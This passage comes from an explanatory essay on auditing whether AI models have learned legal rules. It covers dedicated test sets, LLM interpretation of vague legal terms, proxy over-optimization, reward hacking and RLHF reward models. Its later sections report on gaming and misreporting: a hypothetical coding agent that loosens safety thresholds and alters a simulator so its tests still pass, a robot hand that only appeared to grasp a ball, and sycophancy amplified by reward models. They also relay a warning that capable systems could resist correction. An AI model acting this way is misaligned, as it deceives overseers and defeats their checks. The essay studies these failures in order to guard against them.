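Steging and colleagues investigated whether modern software and more data would solve the problem. They trained each network 50 times and tested it in four ways. The ordinary test used applicants generated like Bench-Capon's. In the single-failure test, every ineligible applicant failed exactly one condition. The last two were *dedicated test sets*, each of which a model can pass only if it has learned one chosen condition. In the age set, every applicant met the other five conditions, so only age and sex decided the answer. The table gives the average accuracy of the simplest network. The larger networks performed similarly.

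| Training data | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age set | Distance set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary cases | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 2,400 single-failure cases | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 ordinary cases | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000 single-failure cases | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

Networks of all three designs trained on the small ordinary training set scored about 99% on the ordinary test but only 50% to 53% on the dedicated sets. Half the applicants in the distance set are eligible, so approving everyone would score 50%. In the age set, 57.5% are ineligible, so refusing everyone would have scored higher than the trained networks did.

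A network that had mastered four conditions and ignored two would score 83% on the single-failure test, because it would wrongly approve a third of the ineligible half. The networks scored 72.4%, so they had evidently also learned the other conditions imperfectly.

More data of the same kind helped only a little, while changing which cases the network saw helped far more. Training on 2,400 single-failure cases produced much better scores on the dedicated sets than training on 50,000 ordinary ones. The smaller of the two improved models lost about three points on the ordinary test, so a buyer who compared only ordinary scores would have picked the worse model.

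To test whether the networks were too small to represent the age and distance conditions, Steging and colleagues built a simplified benefit with only those two conditions and no irrelevant facts. The networks learned both almost perfectly, even from ordinary data. In the full benefit, the other four conditions explained nearly every refusal, so learning age and distance could improve the networks' accuracy only slightly.

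The same thing happened with a real law, the Dutch civil code's rule on when someone who commits a wrongful act has a duty to repair the damage. Steging and colleagues reduced the rule to five conditions over ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on 500 cases, covering about 35% of the possibilities, scored 98% to 99% on the ordinary test. They still scored 91% to 94% on a test set dedicated to *imputability*, the condition that the act can be attributed to the person.

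That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because 112 of the 128 cases in the set are imputable and always answering "yes" would score 87.5%. The networks made their mistakes on the other 16 cases, and Steging and colleagues conclude that the networks had largely ignored imputability. The paper reports an error rate of 87.5% on those 16 cases, but its accuracy figures imply a rate between about 45% and 70%, depending on the network. The training data is again the likely reason for these errors. Of the 912 possible cases without a duty to repair, only those 16 fail on imputability alone, so a balanced training set of 500 cases contains about four of them.

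### How to run the test

Steging and colleagues compare their method to unit testing, in which programmers check one component of a program at a time. It has three steps and does not require access to the inside of the model:

1. Measure accuracy on ordinary cases, and stop if it is poor, since the model is not worth examining further.
2. Choose a condition and build a dedicated test set for it. Every case should clearly meet all the other conditions, while the facts behind the chosen one vary over their full range.
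3. Run the model on the set and compare its answers with the correct ones, case by case as well as in total.

In this small version for the hospital benefit, every applicant is the patient's spouse, is in the UK, has £1,000 in capital and has paid all five contributions. In the first four cases, the patient is staying in a hospital 10 miles away. In the last four, the applicant is a 75-year-old woman.

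| Condition tested | Facts that vary | Correct answer | Model that ignores both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Woman, 58 | No | Yes |
| Age | Woman, 62 | Yes | Yes |
| Age | Man, 62 | No | Yes |
| Age | Man, 67 | Yes | Yes |
| Distance | In-patient, 20 miles | Yes | Yes |
| Distance | In-patient, 80 miles | No | Yes |
| Distance | Out-patient, 20 miles | No | Yes |
| Distance | Out-patient, 80 miles | Yes | Yes |

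The model in the last column gets two out of four on each condition. A model that had learned "people who live near the hospital qualify" would also get two out of four on distance, but it would make different mistakes. The tester should therefore read the individual answers to see what needs fixing. For example, a model that is wrong only about the man of 62 has probably learned a single pension age for everyone.

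A real test needs many more cases. Some should lie far from each limit, to distinguish a model that ignores age from one that sets the threshold a few years off. Bench-Capon's retrained networks got the five-year gap between men and women right but set both thresholds 15 years too low. The tester should also work out what a model would score by always answering "yes" or always answering "no", as the Dutch example shows.

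If the model fails on a condition, the developer can add training cases in which only that condition determines eligibility, then retrain. The next round of testing needs new cases, because reusing the old ones would measure how well the model has memorized them.

### Do explanation tools expose the fault?

Many vendors instead offer explanations of a model's decisions, often made with SHAP or LIME, two common tools that estimate how much each input pushed a particular answer up or down. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij tried both tools on the hospital-benefit networks, whose faults they already knew.

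The tools exposed the fault in the network trained on 2,400 ordinary cases. Sex and patient type were not among the 20 most influential features, and distance ranked no higher than the irrelevant ones. In the network trained on 50,000 ordinary cases, patient type and distance both appeared as important. This network was using the right facts, as someone reading the chart would have concluded, but it used them wrongly and scored only 64% on the distance set.

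A list of important features does not show how the model combines them. The combination matters for this benefit because living far away counts for the applicant if the patient is an out-patient and against the applicant otherwise. Bench-Capon had the same difficulty in 1993 with a cruder technique, which ran a network backwards to see which facts it associated with eligibility. The technique clearly identified the spouse and absence conditions, but it gave middling values for distance and patient type and ranked two irrelevant facts above sex. Explanations like these can therefore provide good evidence that a model is faulty, but only weak evidence that it has learned the rule.

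### The tester has to know the conditions

Nobody can build a dedicated test set for a condition they have not thought of. Bench-Capon stressed that without prior knowledge of the benefit, an examiner who found four conditions in the networks could not have known that two were missing. This limits the method most where people find machine learning most attractive, in areas of law where nobody has managed to write the rule down. (An office that has the complete rule could just write an ordinary program.)

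An auditor can test a model without knowing the whole rule. If they know only that age matters, they can take the file of someone the office rightly approved, change the age to 40, and see whether the model's answer changes. Because the person was rightly approved, the file already meets the other conditions, including any the auditor doesn't know about. The same test works for facts that should make no difference, such as the applicant's street. It cannot reveal an unknown condition that the model has missed, because several different rules may fit all the past decisions. The written list may also be narrower than the law it implements, as the US Supreme Court held of a list of childhood impairments in *Sullivan v. Zebley* (1990).

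How useful real records are for training a model depends on how many conditions refused applicants failed. Bench-Capon suggested that people mostly claim when they have some chance of success, so refused applicants may fail only one or two conditions, which would make their records good training data. But that assumes claimants understand the rules. An office can check by counting the conditions each applicant failed in a sample of refusals, provided that its staff didn't stop assessing a claim at the first failed condition.

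### When a standard has no complete list

As Bench-Capon acknowledged, the hospital benefit looks open-textured only to someone who hasn't seen its six conditions. Many legal standards, such as "reasonable" care, have no such list, and officials and judges have begun asking large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, about these terms. Users can ask these models any question in plain English without first writing a list of conditions.

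*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes *ambiguity collapse*, which happens when a term has several legitimate meanings and a model settles on one, bypassing the argument by which people would normally choose between them. One of the paper's examples is an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" and used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue in 2023. The Bible is a borderline case, but whoever has to decide can't tell that from a yes-or-no answer.

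The heating grant's wording did not determine whether the household heated by a company's computers qualified. This differs from the problem with Bench-Capon's networks, which gave wrong answers to questions that had correct ones. A language model will still give an answer about the household if asked, and a busy official may take it as a finding about the household when it is a decision about what the grant means.

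Courts and agencies also pick one meaning over another, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues single out models because of the scale on which people use them and because users tend to treat a polished reply as final. They also note that a court's choice has a known author and published reasons, and the losing side can appeal it. They do not object to every such choice by a model, since a model often has to pick a meaning to be useful. They make a conceptual argument and do not estimate how often the harm occurs.

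Gur-Arieh and colleagues' main legal example is *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, in which coverage depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom consulted a language model about the word's ordinary meaning. They argue that this assumes there is one correct answer and that a capable model can supply it. Critics have mostly attacked the second assumption, but no improvement in models would settle whether the first is true.

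One proposed remedy uses a model's instability to flag policy wording that may need work. A content-moderation system applies several paraphrases of the same policy to each case and, if the verdicts differ, sends the case to the people who write the policy. A benefits office could do the same with a vague standard, although a model that gives the same answer every time may just be applying its own interpretation consistently.

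### Can models report what ordinary people mean?

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 invented insurance disputes. Researchers had already collected about 30 people's opinions on each dispute. Every model was given each dispute in nine wordings, including one that asked "yes or no", one that asked "no or yes", and one that asked whether the customer was *not* covered. The model reached the same conclusion under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute. Three models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes when asked the basic yes-or-no question.

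GPT-4 came closest to the human majority. Its judgments matched the majority 83% of the time when the cut-off between "covered" and "not covered" was set using the human answers. Always answering "covered" would have matched 61% of the time. GPT-4's striking errors included one about a sculptor who fills a bathtub with paint, which cracks the tub and damages the house. The policy covers a sudden flow of "water" from an internal source. Only 17% of people thought the policy covered the damage, but GPT-4's output strongly favored coverage.

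These results are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The newest models in the study were GPT-4 and open models of up to 70 billion parameters, and the researchers read each judgment from the first word of the reply, so the models could not reason before answering. One of the wordings was a double negative that people also find hard. GPT-4 was already more consistent than the rest, giving the same answer to at least eight of the nine wordings in 68 disputes. The study is better evidence for asking every question in several forms and reporting how often the answer changes.

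Other researchers are more optimistic. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports experiments in which models' judgments about rule violations showed some grasp of the concepts, beyond what memorization would explain. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) argues that models can approximate how lay people judge negligence, consent and the meaning of contracts, and that careful use would improve on courts' current methods. A court that wants to know what most people think could reasonably welcome this, but it should also ask what share of people hold each view. If 55% of people call a trampoline landscaping, a confident "yes" leaves out how closely people are divided.

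### Tests on benefits and claims

Researchers have also begun to test language models on work closer to that of a benefits office. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) covers SNAP, the largest food-assistance program in the United States. It has 459 question scenarios, and policy experts validated the requirements for a good answer to each. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, answered 71.7% correctly, but stronger models have appeared since, so the figure is dated. Vals AI tested models with and without web search, and with and without a longer conversation. SNAP's rules change constantly, and Vals AI found that how well models used their tools mattered more than what they already knew. The test measures advice to the public, and a model that gives good advice could still apply a rule badly to a full case file.

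*InsClaimBench* (2026) comes closer to Bench-Capon's method, though it concerns insurance claims. It asks six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, to judge each rule for a claim, then three broader groups of questions, and finally whether the insurer should pay. The model receives the payout question in a separate request, without its earlier answers on the rules. An auditor can therefore find claims where the model reached the right payout despite misjudging a rule, which an overall score would count as a success. Still, a model that can apply a rule when shown its text might not use that rule when deciding the whole claim, and only cases whose outcome depends on that one rule can show whether it does.

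Real disputes are a useful source of test cases. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) collected 50 contested decisions from CalFresh, California's version of SNAP, covering income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. It translated the statutory rules into a form a computer can check, then tested whether the agency's stated reasons fit them. People who contest a refusal often disagree with the agency about a single condition, so these records should contain more informative examples than a random sample of files. However, the records omit people who were wrongly refused and did not contest the decision.

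Past decisions are a less reliable answer key when the standard calls for judgment. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026) compared models with physicians and psychologists on whether to grant a disability-certification benefit. The experts granted it slightly more often. Both the experts and the models made decisions about long-term assistance that did not reliably follow from their own assessments of how well the person functioned. Scoring the models by their agreement with the experts would have rewarded them for copying this inconsistency.

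*JusticeAxis* (2026) scores models against three references written by lawyers instead of a single answer key. It treats a good legal judgment as lying between rigid rule-following and discretion without any legal basis. A tester can also remove a decisive fact from a case and see whether the model asks for it. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) calls deciding without such a fact "factual presumptuousness".

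### Formally verified law as a reward

*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) proposes having a language model translate the law into a formal programming language and a separate, much simpler program check the result. This is an alternative to testing whether a model has learned the law from examples. The same approach has produced strong systems in mathematics, because a proof checker accepts or rejects each step with certainty. The checker's verdict can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. A translation would receive full reward if it is well formed and passes a set of test cases, partial reward if it is well formed but fails them, and no reward if it is not well formed.

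Open texture is the obvious objection. Heydari and Leowald reply that their proposal is promising if either of two assumptions holds:

- A meaningful part of the law leaves no room for competing interpretations. Their examples include deadlines, tax calculations and eligibility rules.
- Where the law does call for judgment, a computer can still verify some features of a good argument, such as whether it discusses every right that a decision affects.

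German deadlines illustrate the first assumption. Suppose a one-month period begins with a letter that arrives on 31 January 2026. There is no 31 February, so the period would end on the 28th, but that is a Saturday, so the deadline moves to Monday 2 March. Calculating this deadline requires no judgment. For the second assumption, Heydari and Leowald use the American test for whether an activity affects interstate commerce enough for Congress to regulate it. The checker can confirm that an argument addresses all five factors in the right order, but not that the activity is "economic in nature", which is one of the factors.

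Both assumptions seem true of some law, and the first fits much of the hospital benefit. Heydari and Leowald go further and expect the uncertain part to shrink as courts decide more cases. For example, if a court has banned mopeds from a park because they are fast and dangerous, the same reason applies to motorized scooters. They admit that an ambulance raises a reason the court never weighed, so whether the ban covers ambulances stays open until someone decides. Waismann used the example of gold to argue that such surprises never run out, but they could still become rare.

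The more serious problem is that the program may encode the wrong rule, in which case the checker will verify wrong conclusions. The authors call this the *specification gap* and argue that it is smaller than the gap facing ordinary language models, which can both misread the rule and misapply it. This is a fair comparison, and writing law in Catala, the language they build on, has already exposed a bug in the software that calculates French family benefits. The Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI* (2025) describes four experiments in using AI to turn American benefits policy into code, so agencies are interested too. But the full proposal is still a design, and nobody has benchmarked it against other legal AI.

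Heydari and Leowald also claim that a model cannot game this reward, because the checker never rewards an output it cannot certify. That is true of the program's logic, but not of whether the program matches the law. A model could translate the hospital benefit and leave out the distance condition. The program would still be well formed, and it would pass nearly all its test cases if they resembled Bench-Capon's ordinary applicants. Automatically generated tests may not help, because the method Heydari and Leowald suggest explores every branch of the code, and a condition missing from the code has no branch to explore. Their other safeguards, worked examples from legal commentaries and experts who read the code beside the statute, are more likely to catch the omission. The surest protection would be to test, for every condition in the statute, at least one applicant who fails only that condition.

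## What optimization does to qualities the proxy leaves out

A network that never learned the distance condition of the hospital benefit makes the same mistake every time, so an auditor only has to measure the fault once. One measurement is no longer enough when a training algorithm, or a manager with a target, keeps raising a score. The usual warning is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives the example of banks that must hold capital reserves of 3%. Accountants rearrange the balance sheet to fit the legal definition, and the percentage becomes a worse measure of the bank's stability.

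The law as stated is too broad to guide an audit, because people optimize many proxies without harm. Mathematical work since 2020 helps identify which ones are dangerous.

### Why the highest score is often too high

Choosing the option with the highest score can mislead even if the scores are right on average. In an example from Arbital, someone has to choose among ten options. Five are worth 10 each, and their scores are typically off by about 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and their scores are typically off by about 100. Every score is as likely to be too low as too high. Yet one of the bad options will have the highest score about 90% of the time, because at least one of their five scores usually exceeds all the scores of the good options. The highest score therefore usually includes a large upward error, and searching through more options makes this worse.

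Choosing the top score can still be the best strategy. In an example that Arbital credits to the researcher Scott Garrabrant, the proxy and the criterion both follow a bell curve and are positively correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, an option that scores 4 standard deviations above average on the proxy will be about 2 above average on the criterion. That falls short of 4, but lower-scoring options do worse on average.

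Whether selecting on a proxy keeps working depends on how common extreme errors are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarizes recent proofs that selection keeps working if exceptionally good options are more common than exceptionally large errors. As large errors become more common, the top scores stop carrying information about the criterion, and eventually harder selection makes performance on the criterion worse. The proofs cover only particular families of distributions, but they give an auditor a reason to examine the highest-scoring cases separately, because a random sample will contain few of the large errors that selection favors.

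### When measured and unmeasured qualities share a budget

Leaving a quality out of the proxy causes a more systematic problem. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which people care about L qualities and the proxy includes only J of them. More of any quality is better but requires more resources, which are too limited to provide everything. Each quality has a floor, the lowest value it can reach. An optimizer changes the world until the proxy is as high as the resources allow.

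Suppose the city's grant office cares about how many applications it decides (x) and how carefully it decides them (y). The true value of its work is U = x + y. Its staff budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each extra unit of either quality doubles what the office spends on that quality, and neither can fall below 0. (The formulas come from an example in philosopher Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*.) The city's dashboard shows only x, and managers work to raise it.

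| | Speed (x) | Care (y) | True value (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Office has spent its unused budget | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| Office has begun to cut care | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The first step improves true value because the office had budget to spare. After that, x can rise only if y falls. The dashboard improves at every step, but true value eventually drops below where it began. *Over-optimization* means pushing a proxy past the point where the criterion starts to fall. With the same budget, the office could have reached 3.32 on each quality, for a total of 6.64.

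Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimization settles anywhere, every quality the proxy omits is at its minimum. If y were still above 0, the office's managers could raise the proxy by cutting y slightly and putting the freed resources into x, so the office would not yet have settled. Y can fall to 0 this way even if nobody wants careless decisions.

The proof also helps identify harmless omissions, because it applies only when the omitted quality uses up something that could otherwise raise the proxy. If the dashboard left out the politeness of the city's letters, and rude letters took just as long to write as polite ones, the proof would give no reason to expect ruder letters.

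The final true value depends on the floor of y. If y could fall to −5, which might mean decisions careless enough to take money from people entitled to it, the office would end at a true value of −0.68. With a floor of −10, it would end at −5.68. A second theorem generalizes this under a condition called *compactness*, which roughly means that nobody can keep changing the world in one direction forever without either exceeding the budget or making things worse than any chosen level. Under this condition, for any incomplete proxy, true value ends below any given level if the floor of an omitted quality is low enough.

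### Is the loss real?

Neth accepts that omitted qualities fall to their floors but thinks compactness is the wrong explanation of why this is bad. Suppose the grant office starts with 2 units of each quality, for a total of 4. Maximizing x eliminates care but still raises the total to 4.25, so the office ends up better off. Compactness holds here too, so an auditor cannot use it alone to determine whether optimization will do harm. The theorem also requires a sufficiently low floor, and the real floor may not be that low.

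Compactness is also too demanding, because it excludes every measure of value that has a lower limit. The office's value could be re-expressed on a scale from 0 to 1 without changing which outcomes are better. Managers would then make the same bad trades, but compactness would no longer hold.

Neth prefers two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every best achievable state, at least one omitted quality is above its floor. Maximizing the proxy then never reaches the best state.
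- *Actual Balance*: some omitted quality is above its floor today, and every achievable state with that quality at its floor is worse than today. Maximizing the proxy then ends up worse than doing nothing.

With no care at all, the grant office can reach a total of at most 4.25. If it starts at 6, Actual Balance holds and optimization eventually does harm, but if it starts at 4, Actual Balance fails and optimization helps. Minimal Balance holds in both cases because the best achievable total is 6.64.

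Neth's account fits better, at least for auditing a real system. Actual Balance gives the right answer for both starting points, and experienced caseworkers could check it without a formula by asking whether any gain on the dashboard could make up for this quality becoming as bad as it can get. It comes close to assuming its conclusion, though, because it states that the floor is worse than today, so the only thing left to prove is that optimizing the proxy leads there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain more about why trades that start out worthwhile turn bad, because they show that each further unit of the measured quality takes more resources or matters less. Both accounts describe where optimization ends, but not how quickly it gets there.

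Neth also suggests a way to put a value on better measurement. When the office maximizes the proxy, its total is about 2.4 below the best it could achieve. If measuring and pursuing both qualities would cost less than that, in the same units, the city should pay for it.

### Proxies that never reverse the ranking

A proxy can leave something out and still be safe to optimize. In 2022, Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed a strict test. Let J₁ be the true value of a policy and J₂ its value according to the proxy. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, that it ranks in the wrong order:

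J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (true value 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (true value 2). A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom ignores the kitchen but is not hackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy and lower in true value.

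The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing otherwise. It averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A policy that always cleans the kitchen has a true reward of 1 but scores 0 on the proxy, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Randomness lets policies differ by tiny amounts, so a small gain on something the proxy counts can always be combined with a larger loss on something it undervalues. Considering only policies that score near the top of the proxy does not help, because they can still differ by tiny amounts.

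Restricting the policies to a finite list helps, because every true reward then has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor an exact copy of the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the minor technical condition that the policies must differ along more than one dimension of behavior. It also rederives the negative result from a broader theory.

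The theorem for finite lists does not show that a proxy already in use is safe, but a short list makes checking practical. If the city is choosing among six eligibility rules, experts can rank all six by how well they serve a sample of real households. The city can then compare that ranking with the proxy's on each of the 15 pairs of rules.

A proxy that fails the test is hackable, but Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", because the definition counts a misranked pair of policies even if training would never find it. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward would undervalue a policy that solved climate change, but a robot is unlikely to discover that policy while learning to wash dishes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly distinguishes the worst gap possible within a set of policies from the gap a particular search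 encounters. It treats a training step that raises the proxy but lowers independently assessed performance as a sign of over-optimization. Exploits that were present from the start, or that raise the score without changing quality, do not produce this sign.

### Capable agents with fixed objectives

Optimization may become more dangerous as systems become better at it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents with a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. In one example, a utility company rewards a highly capable coding agent for reducing power cuts and passing simulated safety tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so its code still passes. An agent acting at random would struggle to get any change accepted, let alone cause a blackout.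 The company could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but Marklund and colleagues argue there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

Their main theorem sets a minimum on how much information about the designers' wishes the proxy must contain to keep such an agent above a safety threshold:

information needed ≥ D / p

D grows as the threshold rises above what the agent would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary goal. The other term, p, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. Roughly, the proxy has to identify a safe outcome and enough alternatives in case that one is out of reach. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary goal yields 0.01 and p is one in a million. D is then 2.3 bits, and the minimum is 2.3 million bits. Since a yes-or-no judgment carries at most one bit, people would have to make at least 2.3 million of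 them, which would be laborious but possible. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues expect a far larger requirement of millions or billions of terabytes.

The theorem assumes that learning about one outcome teaches the agent nothing about any other. Human preferences are more regular, since someone who objects to one blackout will object to most others. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the requirement stays large if every outcome in a group is equally attainable. But "the lights stay on and nobody is hurt" is much easier to achieve than any exact sequence of events that fits the description. For a group that broad, p could be close to 1, and most of the requirement would disappear. The broader the group, though, the more likely it is to include something people would hate. So the danger depends largely on how well a system generalizes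 from feedback, which the theorem does not establish. The theorem also applies only to objectives that designers fix in advance.

The same paper proves a more hopeful result, which it calls Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, using even a proxy with very little information can beat acting with none, if designers choose the proxy well and limit optimization by the right amount. The proof doesn't specify that amount.

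Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimize general-purpose AI. They argue that no objective fully captures what its designers want, and that training never satisfies the objective exactly. Because nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can calculate in advance when further optimization will become harmful. They warn that by the time it does, very capable systems could resist correction. Developers might set the limit by stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity.

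This argument supports caution better than it supports the prediction that harm is the likely default, because not knowing where the breaking point lies is no evidence that it is close. The warning about resistance also depends on the disputed idea that agents with almost any goal will try to preserve themselves and gain resources, and Maier and colleagues cite work that challenges it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, points out that these mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful or stronger optimization always worse. Developers who cannot locate the breaking point in advance also cannot know where to set a fixed limit, so they still have to watch for a decline during training.

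### Cover more, optimize less, or change the proxy

The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* groups structural remedies into richer objectives, limits on optimization, and evaluators that developers update alongside the policy.

A richer objective is the obvious choice if someone can measure the missing quality. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a system that recommends content, whose designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If no quality can fall below 0, maximizing the sum of just one, two or three of them ends with a true value of 10, 14.1 or 17.3. Including all four gives 20. But a single omitted quality with a very low floor can cancel the gains from the rest. Designers should therefore start with the quality that could do the most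 damage, even if another is easier to measure. (A training rubric that mostly rewards what an answer includes can easily omit the qualities that extra material displaces.)

Designers who cannot add a missing quality to the proxy may still be able to keep that quality from changing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that as long as the omitted qualities stay constant, a suitably built proxy can rise only if true value rises too. The grant office could require caseworkers to keep making all their current checks, which would hold care at 3 and still let speed rise to 3.58. Holding qualities constant is harder when designers do not know which ones they have left out.

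Developers can also stop training early or penalize a policy for moving far from an earlier version. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) shows that its method of training against uncertainty about the true reward is mathematically equivalent to adding a penalty of this general kind. Experiments with reward models have measured where the decline begins, which can help developers choose when to stop. Neth suggests a rule that requires less information, which is stopping when things start getting worse and then looking for a better proxy. But harm can appear late or have another cause. For example, a rise in fuel prices would leave more homes cold no matter how well the grant office was working.

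Changing the proxy during use can recover more of the lost value. When the office has reached 4 units of speed and 2 of care, a little extra staff time adds four times as much value if caseworkers spend it on care than on speed. The city should make care the target until the returns are equal, at 3.32 units each. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated switches like this increase value, provided that the optimizer does not waste resources and that people review the target often enough relative to how fast the optimizer changes things. If the optimizer may waste resources, the only way to guard against the worst case is to switch it off at once.

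Neth objects that this method requires people to know how much each quality currently matters, although they adopted a proxy because they could not measure everything. This is a serious objection to the guarantee, but an office can still use a rougher version of the method. Each month, an experienced caseworker could re-examine 50 randomly chosen decided files, and the office could make care the target whenever the number of mistakes rises.

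## Reward models that stand in for human preference

The quality of a chatbot's answers can't be counted the way the grant office could count the applications it decided, and people cannot read every answer a chatbot produces in training. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgments and train a *reward model* to predict them. The reward model then scores answers in place of a person, and developers train the chatbot (the policy) to raise that score. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

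### From comparisons to a score

A rater reads a question and two answers, a and b, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a number, r, and developers fit it so that

Pr(a rater prefers a to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The function σ converts a gap in scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

Suppose someone who earns €23,000 asks a chatbot about the city's heating grant. Answer a says in two sentences that the limit is €20,000. Answer b praises the question and says in five neat bullet points that the user qualifies. Early in training, the reward model scores answer a at 0.2 and answer b at 1.0, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer a is σ(−0.8) = 31%. The rater looks up the limit and picks answer a. The loss for this comparison is −ln(0.31) = 1.17, and training reduces it by adjusting the weights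 to raise answer a's score and lower answer b's. Once the two scores have swapped, the prediction is 69% and the loss is 0.37.

If 100 raters compared these answers and 70 chose answer a, the best-fitting gap between the scores would be ln(70/30), or about 0.85. The comparisons determine only the gaps between scores for answers to the same question. Adding 5 to both scores would leave every prediction unchanged, so an auditor can't conclude from raw scores that a chatbot answers tax questions better than medical ones.

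### What the comparison leaves out

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) notes that a preference label records which answer won but not why. The rater may have checked a fact, such as an income limit, or may just dislike bullet points, and the reward model receives the same label either way. In one of the paper's experiments, a language model compared answers under a written constitution that discourages *sycophancy* (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy). The reward the researchers fitted to those choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

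Raters are also short of time, and one who doesn't look up the limit may well pick b. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it.

The gap of 0.85 does not show why raters disagreed. It would be the same if every rater were 70% sure of a, or if 70% of raters knew the rule and the rest did not. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate the difficulty of an item from a rater's lasting habits and from passing conditions such as fatigue. They found evidence of all these effects in labels for whether one sentence follows from another. They did not test preference comparisons, but the same check would work there if some raters were given the same pair twice. Unsure raters would change their answers, while raters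 who don't know the rule would repeat their mistake.

### Why lists, length and agreement earn reward

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a collection used to train many public reward models. When only one of two answers used a list, raters picked that answer 65.5% of the time. A reward model given only the answers' formatting would fit those pairs best by adding ln(0.655/0.345) = 0.64 to the score of any answer with a list.

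The bonus for lists is reasonable as a guess about existing answers, since people who write good answers may also organize them well. But a policy in training can add a list to any answer without improving it. Gao and colleagues make the same point about length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to score length, and the policy can then produce long but uninformative answers.

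*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces agreement with the user from the raters to the finished policy. The analysis uses pairs of answers, one endorsing a user's false belief and the other correcting it. For each pair, let p be the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer, and take the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If the average log-odds is above zero and raters' choices follow the σ formula, the fitted reward scores agreement above correction on average.

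Counting wins can therefore mislead an auditor. Suppose raters favor the correction by 55% to 45% in four pairs, and the agreeing answer by 95% to 5% in a fifth. The average log-odds in favor of agreement are (4 × −0.20 + 2.94)/5 = 0.43, so the reward is higher on average for agreement, even though the correction won four of the five pairs.

Raters may favor agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes are a bigger problem when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers. If they are right, having someone else rate the answers would help, but they did not test this.

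The researchers tested how often reward models favor answers that agree with a user's error. For each question containing such an error, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of questions. When the researchers had a reward model choose from increasing numbers of candidate answers, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. This selection can amplify sycophancy only if the model generating the answers sometimes endorses the user's error.

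### Pairs that differ in one feature

An auditor can isolate a feature by comparing two versions of the same answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions in the pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature.

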